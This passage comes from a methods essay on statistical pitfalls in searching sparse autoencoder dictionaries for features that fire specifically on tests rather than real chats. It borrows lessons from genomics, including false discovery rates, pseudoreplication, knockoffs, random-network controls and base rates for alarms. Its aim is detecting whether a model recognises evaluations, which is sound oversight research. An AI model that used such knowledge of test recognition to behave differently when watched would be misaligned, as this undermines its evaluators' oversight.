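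The false discovery rate (FDR) is a better match for this aim. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard definition:

FDR = E[V / (V + S)]

V is the number of false selections and S the number of true ones. The ratio counts as zero when nothing is selected. The usual way to control the FDR at a level q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

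1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th p-value with k × q / m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit, and accept the first k features.

With ten features and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.019, and the rest are above 0.2. The second p-value exceeds its limit, but the fourth is within its limit, so the procedure accepts all four features. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

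How much evidence each feature needs therefore depends on how many others have strong evidence. The table shows the procedure applied to 131,072 features at an FDR of 5 percent, assuming equal numbers of tests and chats, and features that fire only in tests.

| Features accepted together | Largest p-value allowed | Firing documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000038 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.000038 | 15 |
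| 1,000 | 0.00038 | 12 |

These counts apply when researchers name the context in advance. If a feature exclusive to chats would have interested them equally, the required count rises from 22 to 23. A single exception raises it more, because a lone feature that fires in one chat must also fire in 26 tests.

The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. In a TopK dictionary, only a fixed number of features can fire on each token, so the tests may not meet either condition. A stricter version keeps the guarantee under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 12.4 here, and raises the requirements from 22 and 15 documents to 25 and 19. Even then, the FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the search, so any one list can contain more than 5 percent false discoveries.

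Such small p-values also require many shuffles. A shuffle-based test needs more than 2.6 million to reach the limit for a lone feature, though about 26,000 are enough for a group of 100. An exact formula avoids shuffling for simple counts, and removing features that fire too rarely to pass, as described earlier, reduces the number of tests.

### What counts as no difference

In all these calculations, a feature has "no relation to the context" only if it fires at exactly the same rate in both contexts. But tests and chats differ in topic, length and style, so almost any feature will fire slightly more often in one of them, and with enough documents almost any difference becomes significant.

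Schug and colleagues handled this with a null model that allows genes some ordinary variation. In this model, the expression level of a gene without tissue-specific regulation differs from its average by a random factor in each tissue. The factor was typically within about 1.4 in a looser version of the model and about 1.2 in a stricter one. They then simulated how low the entropy of such genes could fall by chance.

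| Typical variation allowed | Entropy cut-off (maximum 4.75 bits) | Human genes below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 4.52 bits | 5,837 of 8,703 (67%) |
| 1.2-fold | 4.62 bits | 7,584 of 8,703 (87%) |

Both rows use the same measurements and the same score. Only the assumption about background variation differs, which changes the cut-off by 0.1 bits and adds 1,747 genes to the list. In mice, the same change raised the share from 69 to 94 percent.

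A search for test-specific features can build in a similar allowance. For example, researchers might treat firing up to twice as often in tests as uninteresting and include it in the null hypothesis. If a feature fires exactly twice as often in tests, each document it fires on has a two-in-three chance of being a test, instead of the one-in-two chance assumed with no allowance. A lone feature that fires only in tests then needs to fire on 37 documents to pass instead of 22, and each feature in a group of 100 needs 26 instead of 15. Both the twofold allowance and the usual choice of no allowance are judgements, and stating the choice lets readers see how much the result depends on it.

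### Cells from the same donor

The calculations also assume that documents are independent. If they aren't, counting each one separately is an error called pseudoreplication. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* that this error affects more than half of published experiments in some fields.

In single-cell genomics, laboratories can measure gene expression in thousands of cells, but the cells often come from only a few donors. Cells from one person share genes and an environment, so they resemble each other more than cells from different people do. If researchers compare patients with healthy donors and count every cell as an independent observation, ordinary differences between people look like effects of the disease.

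In *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021) simulated genes with no difference in expression between two groups of donors. A correct test at the 0.05 threshold should flag 5 percent of them. The default form of MAST, a popular method, flagged 56 percent when each donor contributed 50 cells and 86 to 89 percent when each contributed 500. Increasing the number of donors per group from 5 to 40 barely changed these rates.

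A standard formula explains why. If each donor contributes m cells, and two cells from the same donor have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a group's average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent cells. The number of donors doesn't appear in this factor, so adding donors in the same proportion leaves the test just as overconfident. The formula applies equally to tokens. With documents of 500 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is about 51 times what a token-level test assumes, and a feature with no relation to the context has a 78 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05.

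Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, tested 14 methods on 18 datasets in which the same laboratory had measured the same kind of cells both individually and in bulk. They used the bulk results as the reference. The six best methods all summed the cells of each replicate before testing, a procedure called pseudobulk. To find out whether the summing or the statistical software was responsible, they applied the same software to individual cells, and the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they summed random groups of cells that mixed the replicates. The benefit therefore came from preserving the variation between replicates.

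They also divided untreated samples at random into two groups, so that any gene reported as different between the groups had to be a false discovery. Methods that treated cells as independent still found hundreds of genes. These genes were enriched for hundreds of recognised biological functions, so judging a list of features by whether it has a sensible theme is risky. Genes tend to vary together in functional groups, so a chance difference between donors can produce a coherent list. Features that respond to related content may well vary together too, and produce coherent lists by chance.

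Squair and colleagues also ran an experiment on injured mouse spinal cords, in which they checked some of the disputed genes with a separate laboratory technique. It confirmed five of six genes that only the pseudobulk method had found, but just three of 13 that only the cell-level method had found. The numbers are small, but the results agree with the simulations.

### Averages or mixed models

Researchers agree less about the best remedy. Zimmerman and colleagues recommended mixed models, which keep the individual cells but give each donor its own random deviation from the group average. They considered pseudobulk, which averages the cells from each donor, too cautious. It flagged only about 2 percent of unchanged genes at the 0.05 threshold, so it might miss real differences. Removing each donor's average before testing the cells still flagged between 60 and 86 percent of unchanged genes.

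Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, repeated the simulations with some genes that really did differ, and pseudobulk averages did best. Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld (2022), in *Reply to: A balanced measure*, objected that one of the comparison's measures can rate tests highly even when they produce far too many false positives. They also pointed out that both approaches account for the dependence between cells. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, a comparison of 18 methods, also favours pseudobulk over mixed models. Lee and Han (2024), in *Pseudobulk with proper offsets has the same statistical properties*, prove that the two approaches are equivalent for count data once the pseudobulk analysis includes a suitable adjustment term. Since pseudobulk is also much faster, it is the natural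 choice for a first search over a large dictionary.

Pseudobulk methods may also miss real effects. In *Cell DiffErential Expression by Pooling (CellDEEP) highlights issues in differential gene expression*, Cheng, Kettlewell and colleagues (2026) split samples from the same condition into two artificial groups, as Squair and colleagues had done. MAST flagged between 30 and 60 percent of genes, while DESeq2, a pseudobulk method, flagged at most 2 percent. But in real comparisons of patients and healthy people, pseudobulk methods recovered far fewer of the biological processes the researchers expected.

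Cheng and colleagues propose a compromise that pools about ten cells at a time, so that each donor still supplies many observations. The false positive rate depended heavily on how they pooled the cells and which test they used. It was between 12 and 55 percent when they summed the cells and used MAST, and at most 3 percent when they averaged the cells and used DESeq2. But averaging also rounded many weakly expressed genes down to zero. Pools from the same donor are still not independent, so the improvement may come partly from discarding data. Cutting each document into chunks and counting each chunk as an observation would also produce observations that are not independent.

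### Tokens, documents and benchmarks

Language-model data have at least two levels of dependence, because tokens share a document and documents share a dataset. All the questions in one benchmark may use the same template, come from the same few authors and end with the same instruction. A feature that responds to the template will fire in thousands of these documents, but those firings count as one observation about one benchmark.

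The right level of replication depends on the claim. Researchers can treat questions as replicates to show that a feature fires on questions from a particular benchmark, but they need to treat whole benchmarks as replicates to show that it fires on tests in general, because that claim covers benchmarks they haven't sampled. Lazic and colleagues describe a similar case in animal research. When an experimenter gives a drug to pregnant rodents, the mothers are the genuine replicates, even if the hypothesis is about their offspring.

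This leaves most searches with very little data. Suppose researchers have three test datasets and three datasets of real use. The "test" label can be assigned to three of the six in 20 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value from shuffling the labels is 1/20. Even a feature that fires on every document in the test datasets and never in real use can't have a p-value below 0.05, which is far too high to survive correction for 131,072 features. To accept a lone feature at an FDR of 5 percent, they would need 12 datasets of each kind, which allow about 2.7 million ways to assign the labels. To accept a group of 100 features, they would need nine of each kind.

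Shuffling the labels of individual documents gives much smaller p-values from the same six datasets, but these are evidence only that the datasets differ, which was already accepted, and not for the claim being tested.

Geneticists often work with three or four replicates per group and still report tiny p-values by assuming more about the data. *Multi-Tissue Omics Analyses Reveal Molecular Regulatory Networks for Puberty* (Cánovas, Reverter and colleagues, 2014) compared four heifers before puberty with four after it. A permutation test on these eight animals can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/70, yet the study reports 2,212 differences across eight tissues at P < 0.001. These values come from a model that fits two overlapping distributions to all the genes, one for changed genes and one for unchanged genes, and estimates the probability that each gene belongs to each group.

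Such a probability differs from an ordinary p-value. With 17,832 genes and eight tissues, an ordinary threshold of 0.001 would allow about 143 false positives if nothing had changed. If 0.001 is instead the largest probability that an accepted gene is unchanged, only about two of the 2,212 differences should be false, though this figure depends on the model's accuracy. Such methods could also help with features, since they use thousands of features to estimate ordinary variation between datasets. They would need checking first, because a model designed for gene expression may fit activations badly.

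The artificial comparison used by Squair and colleagues works well for that check. Researchers could take six datasets of real conversations, label three of them "test", and run the complete search, including thresholds, floors and corrections. Any features the search accepts are false discoveries, at least as evidence about testing. There are ten ways to split six datasets into two groups of three, so repeating the search on each split also shows how much the number of false discoveries varies. If the artificial comparisons produce 200 features on average and the real one produces 250, that list deserves little confidence.

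Researchers can use a hierarchical bootstrap to put an error bar on a score. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* adapts this method to cells and donors. Applied to features, it would draw datasets at random with replacement, then draw documents within each chosen dataset. With three datasets per context, the intervals will often be wide, and they may still be too narrow because three datasets can't represent the full range of tests.

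### Choosing and testing on the same data

Even a valid test can produce false discoveries when researchers use the same data to choose features and to test them. Suppose 131,072 features unrelated to testing each fire in ten documents. By chance, about 128 of them will fire only in tests. If someone selects these 128 and tests them on the same documents, each will have a p-value of about 0.001. All of them will pass at an FDR of 5 percent if the correction is for 128 tests instead of 131,072. In fresh documents, their firings would split about evenly between tests and chats.

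The same selection makes real effects look larger than they are, because features near the top of a ranking tend to have scores raised by chance as well as by real specificity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this problem in brain imaging, where analyses that reused the same data produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

To limit false discoveries, researchers can rank the whole dictionary on one part of the data, choose 100 candidates, and check only those on the rest. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 comparisons, a feature that fires only in tests must fire in at least 11 documents in the second part to be significant, compared with 22 in a search of the whole dictionary. The second part also gives less biased estimates of how specific the features are.

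The held-out part should contain different datasets, not just different documents. If each part gets half the questions from a benchmark, a feature that fires on the benchmark's template will pass in both. Holding out whole datasets is hard with three per context, because setting one aside leaves only two for the search. Collecting a new benchmark is often more useful than adding documents from the old ones.

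Choices about the analysis can also act as hidden selection. Five firing thresholds, two ways of pooling tokens and three specificity scores make 30 possible analyses. Reporting only the one with the most impressive list makes chance findings more likely, and correcting for the number of features doesn't account for this. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing their choices before they look at the held-out data. Requiring features to stay near the top in all 30 analyses also reduces the risk of chance findings.

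### Selecting features with knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took a different approach to controlling the FDR, using artificial copies of features known as knockoffs. A knockoff has the same pattern of correlations with the other features as the original does, but it contains no additional information about the label. Researchers fit one model to the originals and the knockoffs together, then compare the weight β of each original with the weight β̃ of its copy:

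W = |β| − |β̃|

For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method accepts every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on the small model Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and accepted 129 of them at a target FDR of 10 percent. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative values.

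The accuracy of the 10 percent figure depends on the copies, which came from a Gaussian distribution with approximately the same averages and covariances as the features. The method's guarantee requires each feature to be interchangeable with its copy, but a feature's activations are never negative and often zero. One of the ten top-ranked features was active in only 5 percent of the sentences. A Gaussian copy of it takes a different non-zero value in almost every sentence, half the time below the average, so it is easy to tell from the original even without the labels. The paper acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in its abstract but later says that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality, which isn't true for copies made this way.

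The activity filter ignores the sentiment labels, so it doesn't cause the false positives that a label-based filter would. But it keeps only 1.6 percent of the dictionary and favours features that fire often or strongly, so a feature for a rare trigger would probably never reach the test. Applying knockoffs to the whole dictionary would be difficult, because the construction that Liao and colleagues describe requires at least twice as many observations as features, or 262,144 documents for 131,072 features.

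The knockoff method doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 features he didn't accept, 75 percent of those tested, are noise or spurious correlations. Controlling the FDR limits errors among the accepted features, but not how many real features are missed. Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If two features both track negative reviews and nearly duplicate each other, the model may give one of them all the weight, and the other will fail the test despite a strong association with sentiment. Similar features also force this type of knockoff to stay close to the originals, which makes real effects harder to detect.

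Of the 383 features, 203 had positive values of W and 180 did not. Pure noise would produce about the same split, so many of these features may be irrelevant to sentiment. But duplicated features and weak knockoffs could also produce it, and the study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The paper calls features with strongly negative W misleading, but some negative values are expected by chance, and the method relies on them to estimate the error rate. The paper also argues that the signal is real because the accepted features' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the others. Some gap was inevitable, since the accepted features are the ones with the highest W. The reported accuracy of 77.4 percent was measured on the sentences used for fitting, so it doesn't show how well the features would predict new reviews.

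Repeating the procedure with new random knockoffs would be a simple improvement, since a borderline feature can pass or fail by luck in a single draw. One of the methods Liao and colleagues propose repeats the selection many times and combines the results by vote. Testing the 129 features on a second set of reviews would be even more convincing.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the thousands of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on language models with random weights. In a randomly initialised version of BERT, some components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of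 film reviews at p < 0.05.

A correction for multiple testing would remove those correlations, but no correction can fix the problem shown by the paper's other experiments. Linear probes predicted sentiment well above chance from every layer of the trained BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Random networks preserve information about which words they receive, and the words alone carry a good deal of information about sentiment and grammar.

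Shuffling the labels shows whether a feature's activity is associated with the context, while comparing against a random network shows whether that association requires anything the model learned. For example, if every test contains the phrase "select the correct option", even a random network may have a feature that fires on "option" and so fires mostly in tests. The association is real and will survive every correction in this section, but it isn't evidence that the model recognises tests.

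Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders readily find such features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They then had a language model explain each sampled feature and scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature fired. The scores for trained and randomised models were similar, especially for the larger models. When they replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, so that the same token no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell to about chance.

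An entropy score did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the texts on which each feature fired most strongly and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models this entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, because most features responded to one or a few tokens. The same score could be used in a search for test-specific features, because a candidate whose activity in tests is spread over many different tokens is harder to explain as a word detector than one that fires only on "option".

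Running the entire search on a random network would be a stronger control. The random network's features have no counterparts in the trained model, so researchers can't compute a p-value for an individual feature, but they can compare totals. If the trained model has 900 features that pass as test-specific and random versions have around 800, most of the 900 may reflect only the wording of the prompts. Each random version needs its own sparse autoencoder, and Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train one on a single high-end graphics processor. Twenty versions, the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, would take about 240 hours.

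Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. One kind of baseline fixed the encoder at random values, another fixed the decoder, and a third let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). The third kind still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length.

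In an experiment with artificial data, they created activations from 3,200 known directions, some active thousands of times as often as others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active. If real dictionaries behave similarly, a rare feature that passes every significance test may not correspond to any single direction the model uses.

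## Unequal samples and the choice of contexts

Most specificity scores don't account for sample size, so they can be misleading when samples are unequal. If one context has far less data than another, many features will look specific to the larger one only because they didn't happen to fire in the smaller sample. The choice of contexts can also distort a ranking, even when each context has plenty of data.

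### How thin sampling creates false specificity

In the RNA fragment counts that Schug and colleagues used, the central nervous system had about 170 times as many fragments as the adrenal gland. A gene that supplies one fragment in 10,000 in both tissues should appear about 33 times in the nervous system sample, but it has an 82 percent chance of being missing from the adrenal sample.

Errors of this kind can affect biological conclusions. CpG islands are stretches of DNA often found at the start of housekeeping genes. Schug and colleagues found them in fewer of the most tissue-specific genes than earlier work had. They suggest that thin sampling in the earlier data had made some housekeeping genes look tissue-specific.

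Adding one to every count, as Schug and colleagues did, is only a partial remedy. If a gene has n of the N fragments from a tissue, and there are G genes, its adjusted level is

w = (n + 1) / (N + G)

With 20,000 genes, the gene in the example typically gets 4.6 per 100,000 in the adrenal gland and 9.7 in the nervous system, so it now looks about half as active in the adrenal gland instead of absent there. But a gene ten times rarer gets 4.6 and 1.2, so it looks almost four times as active in the adrenal gland. The added fragment has a larger effect in a small sample, where it pulls every gene's estimated level towards the average across genes.

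The same thing can happen with features. Suppose researchers have 10,000 tests and 200 chats, and a feature fires in 0.5 percent of both. It will fire in about 50 tests, but it has a 37 percent chance of firing in no chats, which would give it a perfect tau of 1. A significance test allows for the imbalance. Since 98 percent of the documents are tests, 50 firings that all fall in tests have a p-value of about 0.37. The feature would need about 150 firings, all in tests, to get a p-value below 0.05, compared with five if the groups were equal in size.

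### What zero firings can show

If a feature's true firing rate in chats is r, the chance that it fires in none of n independent chats is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 1,000 chats, this chance is about 5 percent when r is 0.3 percent. Zero firings in 1,000 chats therefore rule out rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. The feature could still fire in 3,000 chats a day on a service that handles a million. For other sample sizes, the 95 percent upper limit on r is about 3/n.

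This also sets a lower limit on tau. If the feature's firing rate in tests is a, its true tau could be as low as 1 − 3/(na). The measured tau is 1 in every row of the table below.

| Firing rate in tests | Lowest tau consistent with no firings in 1,000 chats | Chats without a firing needed to show a tau of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 60 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 600 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 30,000 |

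In the last row, the feature might even fire more often in chats than in tests. Rare features therefore need the most data from the other context.

The 0.3 percent limit applies to a single feature chosen in advance. If 10,000 features each fire in 0.3 percent of chats, about 500 of them will not fire in a sample of 1,000 chats. For a limit to hold for all 131,072 features of a dictionary at once, with the same confidence, it must be about 1.5 percent.

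### A score for unequal groups

Everaert and colleagues designed SPECS for groups of different sizes. For tissue d, the score is

p_d = Σ π_k P(Y_k < Y_d)

where the sum runs over every other tissue k. P(Y_k < Y_d) is the probability that a random sample from d has a higher expression level than a random sample from k. To estimate it, they compare every sample from one tissue with every sample from the other. If the levels are 4 and 9 in d and 1, 5 and 6 in k, the sample from d is higher in four of the six pairs, so the estimate is 0.67. A gene scores 1 if it is always higher in d and 0 if it is always lower. If its levels have the same distribution everywhere and ties are rare, it scores about 0.5.

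A tissue's influence depends on its weight π_k, not its number of samples, because the estimate is a share of pairs. The weights can be equal for all tissues or reflect how common each one is in the population of interest. The weights of the other tissues need to add up to 1 for the score to run from 0 to 1. In a search for test-specific features, the weights could reflect how people use the model. A feature that separates tests perfectly from casual chats but not at all from coding requests would score 0.75 with equal weights and 0.6 if coding made up 80 percent of use.

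Everaert and colleagues applied SPECS to 12,766 human samples from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx). The samples came from 31 tissues, with 7 to 1,854 per tissue. The researchers called a gene specific to a tissue if it scored above 0.95 there, and specifically absent if it scored below 0.05. By these cutoffs, the testis had 7,948 specific genes and the oesophagus had two. Blood had 1,989 specifically absent genes, a category that tau can't identify.

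To test whether group size affects the SPECS score, researchers added 100 counts to 50 genes in one tissue, then kept a random 20 to 100 percent of that tissue's samples. The scores did not change significantly. This was an easy test, since the genes had averaged fewer than ten counts before the change, so almost every altered sample would have been higher than almost every other sample at any group size. A better reason to trust SPECS with unequal groups is that the expected share of pairs in which the tissue's sample is higher doesn't depend on the number of samples. The estimate is still noisier in small groups. With seven samples, one low sample can reduce a tissue's score from 1 to 0.86.

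SPECS's advantage over tau appeared when Everaert and colleagues added small constants to the counts. When they multiplied the counts by five, SPECS ranked some of the altered genes lower than the other scores did, because those genes' levels still overlapped with their levels in other tissues. The multiplication experiment is more relevant to features, which are zero on most documents, because multiplying keeps those zeros while adding a constant removes them.

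### Correcting high scores for luck

Everaert and colleagues propose using Tweedie's formula to reduce the top scores, which chance tends to inflate. For a measurement z whose error is normally distributed with a variance of 1, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* gives the formula as

E(μ | z) = z + (d/dz) log p(z)

Here μ is the true value and p(z) is the distribution of the measurements across all genes. Suppose the measurements follow a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 4. The added term is then −z/4, so a measurement of 6 gives an estimate of 4.5. If the variance is only 1, noise explains the whole spread, and the formula reduces every estimate to zero. The formula uses the measurements from all the genes to estimate the correction, and does not require knowing how the true values are distributed.

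The correction takes a lot of computation on large tables, and Everaert and colleagues used the fixed cut-offs to define specific genes in the GTEx data. The correction also assumes normal errors, which is a poor fit for a feature that fires in only a few documents.

### SPECS on mostly silent features

A feature that fires in 60 percent of tests and never in chats has a tau of 1, but its SPECS score for tests is only 0.6. A test where the feature does not fire ties with every chat, and the SPECS formula counts only pairs in which the test has the higher value. The usual definition of AUROC, as in *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, counts each tie as half, which raises the score to 0.8.

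For yes-or-no firing with rate a in tests and b in chats, the two versions are:

- strict: a(1 − b)
- ties counted as half: ½ + (a − b)/2

The table applies them to this feature and to features A and B from the first section.

| | Fires in tests | Fires in chats | Tau | SPECS, strict | SPECS, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent feature | 60% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Feature A | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
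| Feature B | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.048 | 0.52 |

The strict version fails badly on rare features. Feature B fires 24 times as often in tests as in chats, but its score is below 0.05, so the published cut-off would classify it as specifically absent from tests. Any feature that fires in fewer than 5 percent of tests would get the same label.

Counting ties as half fixes this error, but the score then depends only on the difference between the two firing rates. It ranks feature A above feature B, much as the difference of means did in the Gemma pilot. A feature would have to fire in more than 90 percent of tests to score above 0.95. Recording how strongly a feature fires would not help much, because the documents where it doesn't fire would still be tied.

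Tau does not depend on how rarely a feature fires, while SPECS measures how well the feature would distinguish a random test from a random chat, which also depends on sensitivity. SPECS works well for finding one feature that is active in nearly all tests, or for neurons, which are rarely exactly zero. It is a poor choice for finding rare features that fire almost exclusively in tests.

### Base rates

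Neither score predicts how often an alarm based on a feature would be right. Suppose a feature fires in 90 percent of tests and 1 percent of real chats, which gives it a tau of 0.99. In a research sample with equal numbers of each, 99 percent of the documents on which it fires are tests. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is a test, a million prompts include 1,000 tests, of which 900 set off the alarm, and 999,000 chats, of which 9,990 do. Only about 8 percent of the alarms come from tests.

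The calculation is simpler with odds. When the feature fires, the odds that the prompt is a test change by a factor of a/b. With two contexts, this ratio equals 1/(1 − τ). The table shows the effect when one prompt in 1,000 is a test.

| Tau | Factor by which a firing raises the odds | Share of alarms that are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% |

These values of tau are close together at the top of the scale, but they produce very different alarms. It also takes a large sample to distinguish them. For a feature that fires in 90 percent of tests, it takes about 3,300 chats without a firing to show that half the alarms would be right.

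*CAGI* lists insensitivity to the mix of classes as a useful property of AUROC. This helps when comparing features across datasets with different proportions of tests, but it also means an AUROC can't show how many false alarms to expect. Predicting that requires an estimate of how common tests are where the alarm will run.

### Which contexts to include

The testis affects specificity scores even when nearly all the other tissues are in the table. When Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi recalculated tau on subsets of 21 to 26 of their 27 tissues, the subsets that agreed least with the full set all lacked the testis. Some other outliers included the testis but lacked the brain, which has the second-highest number of specific genes. For a gene with a level of 100 in the testis and 1 in every other tissue, removing the testis lowers tau from 0.99 to 0.

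Including many similar tissues causes a different problem, because the genes they share look less specific. Bondhus, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing the transcriptome*, studied a version of the GTEx data in which 13 of the 54 tissues are regions of the brain. A gene that is equally active in all 13 regions and silent elsewhere has a tau of 0.77, below all the usual cut-offs. With only one brain region in the table, its tau would be 1. Their example is OLIG1, a brain gene that looks about as specific as well-known heart and pancreas genes until more brain regions are added.

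They compared scores calculated with one brain region to scores calculated with all 13. Across all genes the two sets agreed closely, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 for the four scores they tested. But the 1 percent of genes whose specificity fell most included unusually many with functions in the brain. A high overall correlation can therefore hide a consistent bias against genes that function in the most heavily sampled organ.

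A typical search for test-specific features would have the same bias, because benchmarks are easy to add. Suppose the table has ten test datasets and three datasets of real use. A feature that fires equally in all ten test datasets and never in real use has a tau of 0.25, while one that fires equally in all three real-use datasets and never in tests has a tau of 0.83. A feature that fires only on the template of a single benchmark has a tau of 1. Each additional benchmark lowers the tau of the general test feature but doesn't change that of the single-benchmark feature.

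### Significant here, but not there

It is a mistake to look for specificity by running a significance test in each context and picking the features that pass in only one, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that the effect is absent.

Suppose researchers measure how much more strongly a feature responds to harmful requests than to harmless ones. The difference is 10 in tests, with a standard error of 4, and 6 in chats, with a standard error of 5. The gap between these two differences is 4, with a standard error of 6.4, which is no evidence that the two contexts differ. Testing each context separately would make the feature seem to respond to harm only in tests, because the p-value is 0.01 in tests and 0.23 in chats.

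Sets of context-specific effects built this way can be mostly wrong. If every effect is equally strong in two contexts and each test independently has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, about a quarter of the effects will be significant in both contexts and half will be significant in only one. Two thirds of the detected effects will then wrongly appear context-specific.

Geneticists ran into this problem when they looked for DNA variants that change a gene's expression in only some tissues. Flutre, Wen and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Joint eQTL Analysis in Multiple Tissues*, reanalysed data on three cell types from 75 people. They first tested each cell type separately at an FDR of 5 percent and compared the lists of significant genes, then fitted one model to all three cell types.

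| Where the variant has an effect | Comparing significant lists | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| All three cell types | 19% | 88% |
| Two cell types | 18% | 6% |
| One cell type | 64% | 6% |

The joint model includes every pattern in which a variant could be active, such as in two cell types but not the third. It calculates how well each pattern explains the data for each gene, and uses all the genes together to estimate how common each pattern is. For the gene CHPT1, a variant had similar estimated effects in all three cell types but was significant only in fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell. The joint model gave a probability close to 1 that the variant was active in all three. The model also detected effects on 1,022 genes, compared with 627 from the separate tests, because it combined weak evidence from several cell types.

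Flutre and colleagues warn against relying on any exact percentage. Their estimate covers only effects strong enough to detect in 75 people, and it is unclear how to classify a variant with a strong effect in one tissue and weak effects in the others. The number of patterns also doubles with each added tissue, so considering all of them becomes impractical with more than about ten tissues.

Geneticists now often use mash (multivariate adaptive shrinkage) for larger comparisons. It learns from many genes how effects vary together across conditions, then uses those patterns to improve each estimate. Zeng, Yang and colleagues used mash on brain tissue from 1,384 donors in *Single-nucleus atlas of cell-type specific genetic regulation in the human brain* (2026). They had first tested each cell type separately and detected effects on 10,913 genes in excitatory neurons but only 414 in endothelial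 cells, which line blood vessels. The number of genes detected rose with the number of cells, so counting significant genes would exaggerate how many of the effects are specific to neurons.

Mash reports a local false sign rate for each effect, roughly the probability that the true effect is zero or has the opposite sign to the estimate. With p = 1 minus this rate, Zeng and colleagues calculate the probability that an effect is specific to cell type 1 as

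p₁ × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

This tests whether an effect is present in one cell type and absent in the others. With a probability cutoff of 0.5, 981 of the 14,258 genes with any detected effect had effects specific to one of eight broad cell classes. With a cutoff of 0.8, 630 did.

The formula gives a conservative estimate of the probability that an effect is present, but it overstates the probability that the effect is absent. Suppose an effect has a 40 percent chance of being zero, a 35 percent chance of being positive and a 25 percent chance of being negative. Its false sign rate is 65 percent, so the formula uses 0.65 as the probability of no effect instead of the correct 0.40. The formula also assumes that the probabilities for different cell types are independent.

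Setting a threshold on effect size avoids some of these difficulties. *Transcriptome analysis in osteoarthritis primary tissues identifies high-confidence effector genes* counts an effect as shared if its false sign rate is below 5 percent and its size is within a factor of two of the largest effect in any tissue. Researchers could similarly set a minimum ratio between a feature's firing rates in different contexts and require the ratio's whole confidence interval to lie above that minimum.

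### Correcting for unequal samples

The simplest correction is to draw equal numbers of documents from each context. In the example with 10,000 tests and 200 chats, this means keeping only 200 tests. A feature that fires in 0.5 percent of the documents in each context then has a 23 percent chance of firing in some tests and no chats, compared with 37 percent before. It has the same 23 percent chance of firing in some chats and no tests. Equal sampling therefore leaves many false test-specific features, but it makes false chat-specific ones equally common. If neither context has many truly specific features, finding about as many chat-only as test-only features suggests that most of both lists are due to chance. Repeated draws can use all the tests, but they add no information about the chats.

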